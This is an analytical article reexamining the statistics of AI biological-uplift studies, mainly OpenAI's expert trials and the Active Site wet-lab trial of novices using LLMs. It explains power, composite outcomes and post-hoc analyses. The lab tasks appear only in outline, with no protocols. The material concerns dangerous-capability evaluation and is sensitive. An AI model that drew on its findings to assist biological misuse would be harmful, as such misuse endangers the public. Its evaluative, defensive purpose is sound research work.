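Despite the non-significant result, OpenAI wrote that the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and that the study was large enough to detect only very large effects. It also warned against relying on statistical significance alone, because standard methods are designed to limit false positives, but a false negative could be much more harmful when the question is whether a model is dangerous. By that reasoning, the correction OpenAI applied might be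 too strict for its purpose.

*Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* also calls it "absurd" to reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives without weighing how harmful and how frequent each kind of error is. For uplift studies, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend lenient corrections in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, because the Bonferroni correction "can hide real risks". They want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and to recruit enough participants for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters. If OpenAI had published the raw p-value for total accuracy, much of the argument with Marcus would have been unnecessary.

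Strict standards also have advantages. *The STROBE guidelines and the Αristotelian mesotes curve* notes, in its discussion of clinical research, that a finding that survives Bonferroni's correction is unlikely to be a fluke. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. It also recommends exact p-values and graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of a simple verdict.

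That threshold suits a claim that AI makes programmers more productive, because a false positive would mislead buyers while a false negative would do little harm. In a study of dangerous capabilities with 25 people per group, it would reduce the power to detect an uplift of 0.7 standard deviations from 79% to 43%, even with a single test. The graded labels would still have helped OpenAI, because "suggestive evidence of uplift in accuracy" describes its result better than "significant" or "not significant".

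One way to limit both kinds of error is to use a lenient test first and then check any positive result with a stricter one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping preliminary screening signals separate from confirmed findings. The study, led by Amazon, examined plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and confirmed a material uplift only for radiological ones. Marcus similarly proposed that OpenAI use a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test with no correction.

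OpenAI ran another human study, on GPT-4o, with questions covering the same five stages. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary model or a research-only version that did not refuse. This removed one ambiguity of the first trial, in which only the experts had the unrestricted model. But the system card reports the results as pass rates, which again reduce each answer to a pass or a fail.

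## Few successes and a positive trend in the largest laboratory trial

A pass-or-fail measure loses the most information when almost everyone fails, as happened in the Active Site trial, the largest and longest study of whether LLMs help novices with physical laboratory work. Only 9 of the 153 participants passed all three core tasks, 4 in the AI group and 5 in the internet-only group. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and at nearly every step within them. Readers can therefore cite the trial as evidence that AI did not help or that it helped a little with almost everything.

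### The participants and their tasks

The trial's participants differed from average members of the public. Most were bachelor's students in scientific or technical subjects, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers' own summary of the trial. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115, against a population average of 100.

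Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The warm-up was pipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring RNA. Together, the core tasks represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied equipment and materials but almost no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods.

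"Completing the core sequence" meant passing three separate tests. The researchers deliberately chose unconnected tasks, so participants did not take one product from start to finish. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain a weak result. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using an AI tool at least once, which is too few to hide a large effect.

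Hong and colleagues made two changes during the study that affect the results. They replaced their preregistered z-test, which is unreliable when very few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test. After the laboratory work ended, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production, because the materials they had supplied limited how much anyone could produce. They made both changes before learning which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen them to favor either group.

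| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet-only group (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
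| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks (primary outcome)** | **4 (5%)** | **5 (7%)** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** | **0.76** |

### Why nine successes say so little

If the AI had no effect, a p-value of 0.76 would be unsurprising, but with only nine successes, so would many other results.

The formula for the standard error shows why. On the logarithmic scale, it is

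√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, where 4 and 5 are the numbers of people who succeeded in each group. The 144 people who failed add almost nothing to its precision. If half of each group had succeeded, the same 153 people would have given a standard error of 0.16, and the ends of the interval would have been within about 37% of the estimate. In the actual trial, the upper end is more than three times the estimate.

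Different outcomes for three participants could also have reversed the direction of the result. With two more completions in the AI group and one fewer in the internet-only group, the risk ratio would have been 1.48 instead of 0.79.

The primary outcome was a composite of several results. Active Site chose it because someone who fails at any of the core tasks can't build a virus. The composite is therefore more relevant to the danger than any single task, but it also makes success rare. If three tasks each had a 50% success rate, and success on one were unrelated to success on the others, 12.5% of people would succeed at all three.

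If success on each task had been independent of success on the others, the task results would imply only about 1.5 completions in the AI group and 0.9 in the internet-only group. The actual numbers were higher because capable people tended to pass several tasks, and because participants needed living cells before they could attempt virus production.

A composite therefore depends on *who* passes each task as well as on how many do. The AI group had 26 passes on the two hardest core tasks (12 in DNA assembly and 14 in virus production), compared with 23 in the internet-only group, but fewer people in the AI group passed all three tasks. Multiplying each group's success rates for the three tasks would give a risk ratio of 1.62, about twice the observed 0.79. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

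Active Site argues that differences were easier to detect on the individual tasks because their success rates were closer to 50%. This is true of cell culture, but between 7% and 18% of participants passed DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement, so differences on those tasks were also hard to detect.

### How the trial lost its power

The researchers had planned for many more successes. They assumed a success rate for each core task, allowed for some correlation between tasks, and calculated how many people would complete all three.

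| Task | Assumed: internet-only | Assumed: AI | Observed: internet-only | Observed: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the assumed rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The researchers recruited that many, but DNA assembly and virus production were far harder than pilot work and expert advisers had led them to expect. They had also expected the AI to help most with DNA assembly, which involves a lot of computer work, and least with cell culture, but the results showed the opposite.

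Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the completion rate seen in the internet-only group, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (an increase from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (an increase from 6.6% to about 17%). This is a fair way to show how much the low success rate reduced the trial's power, because the researchers combined the observed base rate with hypothetical effects. They avoided plugging in the observed effect, which often makes power calculations done after a study circular.

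Five people in the internet-only group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions, or 2.6 times the internet-only rate, for a significant result. If 10 people in the AI group had finished, their success rate would have been almost exactly double the internet-only rate, but the difference would still not have been significant (one-sided p = 0.14).

How large would a trial have to be to detect a doubling reliably? For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula is

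n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 6.6%, p₂ is 13.2% and p̄ is their average. The answer is about 250 people per group, or 500 in all, more than three times the size of the actual trial. Ruling out a doubling is harder still. If the AI truly made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval lay below a ratio of 2.

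Trials of that size would take a lot of money and skilled staff. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one co-author of the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and says that a team of four worked on it for more than a year. The co-author considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Making the tasks easier or giving people longer would raise the number of successes, so either might be a cheaper way to gain statistical power than tripling the number of participants. But an easier task may also be less relevant to the risk.

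### What the trial rules out

The estimated absolute difference in completion rates is −1.4 percentage points. The textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6. The published interval is −9.9 to +6.9, calculated with a method that works better for small counts.

The interval excludes some large effects. The researchers had designed the trial around a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside it. Forecasters had also expected too much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group, a gain of 15 points. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did.

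AI could still have doubled the completion rate, though a doubling from a rate below 6.6% fits the results better. If the true rate had been 6.6% without AI and 13.2% with it, the AI group would have averaged 10 completions, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been only 2%. But with only five completions among 76 people, the true internet-only rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, we would expect about three and six completions, and the observed five and four would not be surprising.

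Whether the trial excludes a "large" effect depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The trial excludes a gain of 15 percentage points but not a doubling of the success rate. When very few people succeed at a task, even a large relative increase adds few percentage points. If only 1 novice in 100 could complete the sequence without AI, raising that rate fivefold would add just 4 points. A study could therefore exclude a 15-point gain and still provide almost no evidence about whether AI makes success several times more likely.

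### Cell culture and the 0.05 threshold

The strongest sign of uplift on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group passed, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. The difference is 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to +28.1. The one-sided p-value is 0.059, just above the threshold for statistical significance.

A p-value of 0.059 means much the same as one of 0.049. The z-test that the researchers first registered, in its simplest form, would have given about 0.042. They dropped it because there were few successes. That was true of the core sequence but hardly of cell culture, which 95 people passed. A two-sided test, however, would have given roughly 0.1. All of these p-values come from the same result, in which 53 people passed cell culture with AI and 42 passed without it.

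The trial also had five tasks, and cell culture stands out because it had the lowest p-value. If the AI had no effect on any task, at least one of five independent tests would give a p-value of 0.059 or lower about 26% of the time. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this, arguing that each task tests a separate skill. By Rubin's reasoning, no correction is needed for a reader who was interested in cell culture from the start, but a reader who picked it out for its low p-value should be more cautious.

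The two groups' pass rates for cell culture did differ significantly among the 128 people who completed the study, which in most cases meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this "per-protocol" analysis, 51 of 64 people in the AI group passed (80%), compared with 40 of 64 in the internet-only group (62.5%; p = 0.025).

Participants decided whether to keep attending after they had been assigned to a group, so random assignment does not guarantee that the people who remained in each group were alike. If struggling novices with only the internet gave up, while similar people with a chatbot stayed because it encouraged them, the remaining internet-only group would be more capable on average than the remaining chatbot group, and the comparison would underestimate the AI's benefit. If the chatbot instead frustrated weaker participants until they left, the comparison would exaggerate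 the benefit.

The smaller analysis excluded 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet-only group, so there is no obvious sign of either problem, though the kinds of people excluded could still have differed between the groups. The smaller analysis also provides less new evidence than its lower p-value suggests. Two of the people excluded from each group had passed cell culture, so the AI group had 11 more successes than the internet-only group in both analyses. The p-value fell because most of the people excluded had failed, not because the gap in successes grew.

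The time people took is better evidence. The researchers had listed time to success in advance as an exploratory outcome, and they analysed everyone in their assigned group. The median time to pass cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 days without it (one-sided p = 0.012). The average time, counting people who never passed as taking the whole study period, was about six days shorter with AI (p = 0.02). The AI group also needed fewer attempts.

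Completion times, like average scores, contain information that a pass rate leaves out. The AI group was faster in cell culture, but by the end of the eight weeks this had not led to faster completion of all three tasks in the core sequence, where the groups' average times differed by only about a tenth of a day.

### Sixteen steps out of seventeen

The researchers also divided each task into steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first usable result. Across the three core tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on 16 of the 17 steps. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly, where the internet-only group had 14 successes and the AI group had 12.

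The steps are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each were a separate coin flip. In that case, the chance of at least 16 heads in 17 flips would be about 1 in 7,300.

Someone can reach the fourth step of a task only after passing the first three. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, that group will probably also lead at later steps, even if the AI gave no further help. One early difference can therefore be counted five or six times. The three core tasks are also correlated, as OpenAI's were, because the same people did all of them. In the AI group, 12 people already had a bachelor's degree, compared with 3 in the internet-only group. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but random assignment can produce such imbalances, and each could influence many steps at once.

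The next table gives the probability that the AI group would lead at 16 or more of 17 steps if the AI had no effect, again assuming that the differences between groups follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the differences at any two steps | Probability of leading at 16 or more of 17 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 (coin flips) | 1 in 7,300 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 9 |

A lead at 16 of 17 steps is still mild evidence of uplift, but readers who treat the steps as 17 independent confirmations will greatly overestimate its strength.

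The count also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. They set an intermediate milestone for each of the last four tasks. For virus production, ten people in each group reached it, so the AI group's percentage was very slightly lower. The step analysis used an easier standard at that point, and the AI group led by that standard. Some of the steps were also poor indicators of progress. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 56 people in the AI group were recorded as requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly, but only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt.

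Adding up the tasks each person passed is a simpler way to avoid counting the same person many times. The AI group passed an average of 1.95 of the five tasks, and the internet-only group passed 1.70. If success on different tasks were unrelated, the one-sided p-value for this difference would be about 0.035. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3 between tasks, it would be about 0.11. Both results favour some uplift, but much less strongly than the count of steps appears to.

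Hong and colleagues used a more formal method, an ordinal model, to estimate how much the AI changed the odds of getting further in a task, based on the furthest step each person reached. The model counts each person once per task instead of treating each step as a separate experiment. The estimated probability that the AI's effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they may sound. When the prior has little influence, an 81% probability that an effect is positive corresponds roughly to a one-sided p-value of 0.19, and a 96% probability to 0.04. The percentages also describe only the direction of the effect, so a 96% probability that AI helps is compatible with a benefit too small to matter.

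The ordinal model also assumes that AI has the same proportional effect at every step, which fits DNA assembly poorly. In the AI group, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 went on to pass, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet-only group. If AI helps people get most of the way but doesn't help them finish, an average over all the steps will hide the part that matters most for safety. Alternatively, more of them might have finished with another few weeks. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

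### How the pooled estimate works

No single task had enough participants for a precise estimate, so Hong and colleagues also combined data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that LLM access increased success on a "typical" task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

There are two obvious ways to analyse five tasks. One is to estimate each task separately, which gives wide intervals because each estimate uses only its own data. The other is to assume that the AI has the same effect on every task and merge the data, which gives a narrow interval but may be wrong. **Partial pooling** lies between them. The model treats the effect on each task as a draw from a bell curve,

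effect on task *t* ~ Normal(μ, τ²),

where μ is the average effect and τ is how much effects vary between tasks. If τ is zero, all the tasks share one effect. If τ is very large, the tasks have nothing to teach each other. The model estimates τ from the data along with everything else. Statisticians in drug development use the same structure to decide how far past trials should inform a new one, as training material from the drug company Novartis shows.

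Partial pooling pulls each task's estimate towards the average, and the least certain estimates move furthest. In a simple version of the model, the weight on a task's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of that estimate, and the remaining weight goes to the average. The standard errors of the log odds ratios are about 0.34 for cell culture and 0.59 for RNA measurement, which only 13 people passed. If τ were 0.3, the weight would be about 44% for cell culture and 20% for RNA measurement. RNA measurement gets less weight because an extreme result based on 13 successes is more likely to be luck than one based on 95.

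The researchers' model also included a skill level for each participant to account for the same people doing all five tasks. Without it, each participant would have counted as five people.

The figure of 1.42 is the predicted effect on a new task drawn from the same bell curve. Its interval is wide because the average effect is uncertain and because five tasks are too few to estimate precisely how much effects vary. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about an 85% chance that AI helps on such a task and about a 13% chance that it at least doubles the success rate.

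The prediction also relies on exchangeability, the assumption that nothing known in advance suggests the AI will help more with some tasks than with others. The researchers' planning contradicts this, since they expected a much larger benefit in DNA assembly than in cell culture. A task that differs from all five, such as obtaining materials without being noticed, is not "typical" in the model's sense.

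### Why analyses chosen afterwards earn less trust

The pooled estimate was post hoc, meaning the researchers planned it after seeing the results. Such analyses deserve less trust even when everyone acts in good faith. After a disappointing primary outcome, researchers tend to look for a more sensitive measure. They can choose final passes, milestones, steps, attempts, time, or some combination, and analyse each in several ways. They are more likely to notice and remember an analysis that shows a trend, so the ones they report may be a favourable selection.

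Bayesian methods do not remove this problem. A credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 accounts for chance, given the model, but not for the other models the researchers might have used. They compared four versions and published all the results. Their preferred version, which pooled effects across tasks, predicted held-out results only slightly better than one that estimated each task's effect separately, so the data gave little reason to prefer pooling.

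Several features of this analysis nevertheless make it more credible than a typical post-hoc finding. It uses all five tasks, including the one where the AI group did worse, so nobody selected only the favourable ones. The researchers had planned to measure these outcomes, assessors scored them blind, and the code is public. The estimate is also modest, and its interval includes the possibility that AI hindered participants, which makes it less likely that the analysis was chosen to produce a dramatic result.

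A post-hoc trend is most useful for deciding what to test next. For a second trial, researchers could choose the number of tasks passed, or the time taken in cell culture, as the primary outcome in advance. If the trend is real, it should appear again in that outcome.

### Figures that readers confuse

The trial produced several similar numbers that answer different questions.

| Figure | What it describes | Evidence behind it |
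|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Effect on completing the core sequence | The nine completions alone |
| 0.69–2.35, rounded to "0.69x and 2.4x" | Effect on completing the core sequence | A model that also draws on the individual tasks |
| 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Effect on success in a "typical" task | The pooled Bayesian model |
| 16 of 17 steps | Steps at which the AI group led | The three core tasks |
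| 21 of 22 steps | Steps at which the AI group led | The core tasks and RNA measurement |

The confidence interval for completing three tasks and the credible interval for passing one task coincidentally have the same upper bound, 2.62. Hong and colleagues write that their Bayesian estimates exclude average task-level effects above 2.6. A reader who checks that statement against the primary outcome will find a matching number and may wrongly conclude that it is the same result.

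Active Site's public summary reports completion rates of 5% and 7%, then gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice. The nine completions can't support such a narrow range. It depends on the assumption that results on individual tasks are informative about the whole sequence, which is reasonable but should be made clear to the reader. The interval from the completions alone extends down to 0.24, which would mean that AI cut the success rate by about three-quarters. The statistical model makes such a large drop look very unlikely, because the AI group did no worse on most of the individual tasks.

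The two counts of steps differ because one covers only the 17 steps in the core tasks, while the other also includes five steps from RNA measurement. The AI group led at all five of the added steps, but they add less evidence than the larger count suggests because the same people performed them.

These results are easy to mix up. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an otherwise accurate summary of the trial, describes a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The 1.4 refers to passing a whole task, whereas the analysis of steps produced odds ratios and the probabilities of 81% to 96%. The difference matters because succeeding at a task is more worrying than getting one step further.

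### The strongest claim in each direction

Someone arguing that the models were safe can say that mid-2025 LLMs did not raise completion of the core sequence by more than about 7 percentage points among novices working alone for eight weeks. That would be enough to show "no uplift of concern" if the smallest effect that matters were 10 points, but not if it were 5 points or a doubling. Active Site writes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is right in percentage points, but for relative effects it depends on the pooled model, and even that model's interval for the core sequence includes a doubling.

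The strongest evidence of uplift is from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded sooner and probably more often. Across individual laboratory tasks more generally, the AI probably gave a modest benefit, with a best estimate of about 40%, though no benefit is still plausible. The paper goes a little further, stating that LLM access improved cell culture performance, which the results on speed support better than the pass rate does. METR more cautiously reports that the AI showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on success across all three tasks.

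The trial gave only an imprecise estimate of the AI's effect on completing the whole sequence. The same headline would have been likely whether the AI halved the success rate or doubled it.

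## Why the AI group did no better

Even if the Active Site trial had been large enough to show that mid-2025 models made no difference to completing the core sequence, readers would still not know what to expect from 2026 models. A null result for one model predicts the effect of the next only if the cause of the null result is still present.

The cause isn't obvious, because the models had done very well on written tests. According to the account METR published, OpenAI's o3, which the AI group could use from the first day, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

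The models may have given wrong advice despite their scores. Or they may have been capable of good advice, but novices didn't know what to ask or couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers call getting a model to show its full ability **elicitation**. The advice may also have been good and the novices may have understood it, but the work required **tacit knowledge**, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

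| Cause of the missing effect | What a better model would change | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | It would remove the problem directly | Specialised software that checks the model's answers |
| Poor elicitation or judgement by the user | It would help if it coped with vague questions or asked for missing information | Practice, training, better interfaces |
| Hands-on skill | Little, unless it could watch people work or control machines | Weeks of practice, video demonstrations |

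A null result caused by wrong advice from the model is likely to go out of date fastest. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on newer models and classed 22 as expired, mostly capability failures that newer models no longer show.

The causes also compound, because a novice needs good advice, the sense to follow it and the skill to carry it out. If each goes right half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in eight succeeds. Perfect advice would double the success rate, but three attempts in four would still fail.

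### How participants used the models

The AI group did use the models. Its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used LLMs more than any single website. But their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) over the eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Someone who never shows the model a photograph of their cells or equipment leaves out information an expert adviser would want, so this looks like a failure of elicitation. The true share may be lower, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, and some people may have sent their images there.

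Participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task on which the researchers tested this. The odds ratio was 1.39 for tokens per session (95% confidence interval 0.71–2.73) and 0.95 for images uploaded (0.59–1.52). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings more success, and they suggest that participants may have needed better prompting skills than a four-hour course could teach.

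That may be right, but this null result also has a wide interval, and the data are compatible with heavier use more than doubling the odds of success. Participants also chose how much to use the models. People who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, while keen people may both ask more and work harder, which would exaggerate one.

If poor elicitation were the main obstacle, people with prior LLM experience should have gained more from access. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign of this either (p = 0.12). But detecting a difference in benefit between two equal halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting a benefit of the same size in everyone, and this trial was already too small. Every participant also took the same course, so the trial didn't test the effect of longer training.

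Scores on the non-verbal reasoning test had almost the same association with success in cell culture in both groups. The odds ratio was 1.95 (p = 0.020) in the internet-only group and 1.84 (p = 0.075) in the AI group, and a direct test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.90. Here too, a result that is significant in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, so it isn't evidence that AI makes up for lower ability.

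Between weeks 2 and 8, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that the models *would have* helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so general discouragement doesn't explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues infer that the AI group had run into the models' limits, whereas the internet-only group had no chance to test its belief about the models. But the fall in confidence doesn't show which limits the AI group ran into, because someone who follows bad advice may be as disappointed with the chatbot as someone who follows good advice but spoils the sample.

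Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. This ranking is the best survey evidence for the hands-on explanation, but it shows only that YouTube ranked above any single LLM. The AI group divided its time among models from three companies, so YouTube could come first even if more people found LLMs as a whole helpful.

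The popularity of YouTube may also help explain why the AI group did no better, because both groups could watch the same videos. If novices learn the hands-on skills from videos, the AI group had no advantage in learning them. A chatbot could then be useful for everything else and still make little difference to how many people finished.

### Wrong choices in DNA assembly

The chat transcripts provide more direct evidence of wrong advice. According to Hong and colleagues, participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture. DNA assembly was harder, because the models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

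In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND published a more detailed study of this task. Rodriguez and colleagues expected LLMs to be especially useful for deciding which of the supplied materials to use, so they chose that step, which people could do entirely on a computer.

Many people in the AI group requested several materials, only some of which were right. The trial's researchers had still coded 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 people completed the task, so this coding made it appear that most of the others had chosen well and then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

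| AI group in DNA assembly | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Originally coded as requesting the correct materials | 56 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The recoding reduces the number of apparent hands-on failures from 44 to 17. The other people who failed had used the wrong materials or the wrong method, so their last attempt could not have worked however skilled they were. Of the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56 who requested materials.

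Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the highest possible hands-on success rate. They point out that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have made some other mistake at the bench. People who chose well were probably more careful on average, so the rest might have succeeded less often even with the right materials. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 59%.

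Using the last attempt could also make advice look more important than it was, because participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who began with the right materials, failed because of a hands-on error and therefore switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly.

Even so, a rough calculation shows how much the advice might have mattered. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet-only group. Its success rate would have been about 1.75 times the internet-only rate, on a task where the trial found no sign of uplift. This figure is optimistic, for the reasons above, but a single computational step could have hidden a substantial effect.

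These counts explain why people in the AI group failed, but not why they did no better than people with only the internet, who also had to choose their materials without being given the answer. To know how much the wrong choices reduced uplift, researchers need notebook counts for both groups. The finding that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates isn't enough, because it relies on the kind of coding that proved misleading for the AI group.

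In the transcripts, models frequently gave incorrect advice, but part of the reason may be how users asked their questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model to choose correctly if the user gave it enough context. A novice who described the problem vaguely or left out the relevant files might have received a poor answer from a model that could have given a good one.

### Whether newer models would have helped

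Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones do not, and performed much worse when prompts were poorly written. They conclude that future studies could find greater uplift.

The result for poor prompts matters most for novices. If a model can infer what a confused beginner needs, part of the elicitation problem can disappear without users learning anything. The line between the model's failures and the user's failures therefore moves as models improve.

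Tests without human participants show progress too. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, including ones that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Many of the easier tasks no longer distinguish between models.

However, better answers do not translate directly into more successes. Researchers can put a participant's old questions to a new model, but only the first question is a fair test, because each later message replied to something the old model had written. If the first answer had been better, the participant would have asked something else, or perhaps nothing.

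A replayed conversation also leaves out the person, who might misunderstand the advice, ignore it or trust a wrong answer from somewhere else. The grader of the new answers knows the correct choice, which the novice did not. Even with the right materials, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and at least 17 of the 29 well-equipped participants failed at it.

The choice of step also affects the comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a step whose outcomes they could easily verify, and DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse. An improvement in DNA assembly is weak evidence of improvement on steps that depend on sight and touch. Replaying old conversations is an easy way to check whether a known mistake persists, but measuring uplift from a new model requires another trial.

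### How hard the hands-on skills are to learn

Readers of the original trial disagreed about the hands-on explanation from the start. Some thought the null result confirmed how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models were not advanced enough. The disagreement matters in practice because many people expect the need for tacit knowledge to protect against misuse however good the models' advice becomes.

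*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates how long each kind takes to acquire.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
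| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they object to treating the whole table as a barrier. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse require only foundational skills, and inexperience is poor protection against such misuse because it doesn't last. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

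Those numbers show that basic skills are common. They are weaker evidence that a person can learn these skills alone, because students have teachers, working laboratories and classmates who notice mistakes. The Active Site trial is a better test of learning alone, since nobody taught the participants any techniques.

Its results for cell culture favour Jia and colleagues. Sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye are standard examples of skills that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group passed. Hong and colleagues say that this was much higher than they had anticipated and that it challenges the assumption that such work is difficult without a mentor. (Their own sample-size calculation had assumed almost the same pass rate, so it can't have surprised everyone involved.)

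The results across tasks also fit poorly with the idea that AI fails to help because text can't teach manual skills. In Active Site's results, the AI group was ahead in cell culture and slightly behind in DNA assembly. More of the work in DNA assembly happens on a computer, so if manual skill had been the obstacle, AI would more likely have helped there than in cell culture. With these sample sizes, the difference between the tasks could be due to chance.

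However, fewer than one person in five in either group passed DNA assembly or virus production. Wrong choices can't explain all of these failures, because more than half of the people who had the right materials and method for DNA assembly still failed. The trial was also easier than an independent project, which would require more of the judgement that Jia and colleagues think takes years to develop.

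Both sides can therefore accept the trial's results. They disagree about which skills a dangerous project needs, and a study of harmless, separate tasks can't settle that.

Even a real hands-on barrier may not be permanent, because machines can do some of the work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an LLM wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which completed a DNA assembly in all three experiments. People passed error messages back to the model until the instructions ran. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and a novice would need access to such a robot. But the demonstration shows a way for better models to help people without improving their manual skills.

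### Complete plans still fail

If wrong advice was the main cause and newer models have stopped giving it, the next trial should find a large effect. Evidence from October 2026 suggests that newer models have solved only part of the problem. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on planning DNA assembly from beginning to end. Benchling, which makes laboratory software, led the project.

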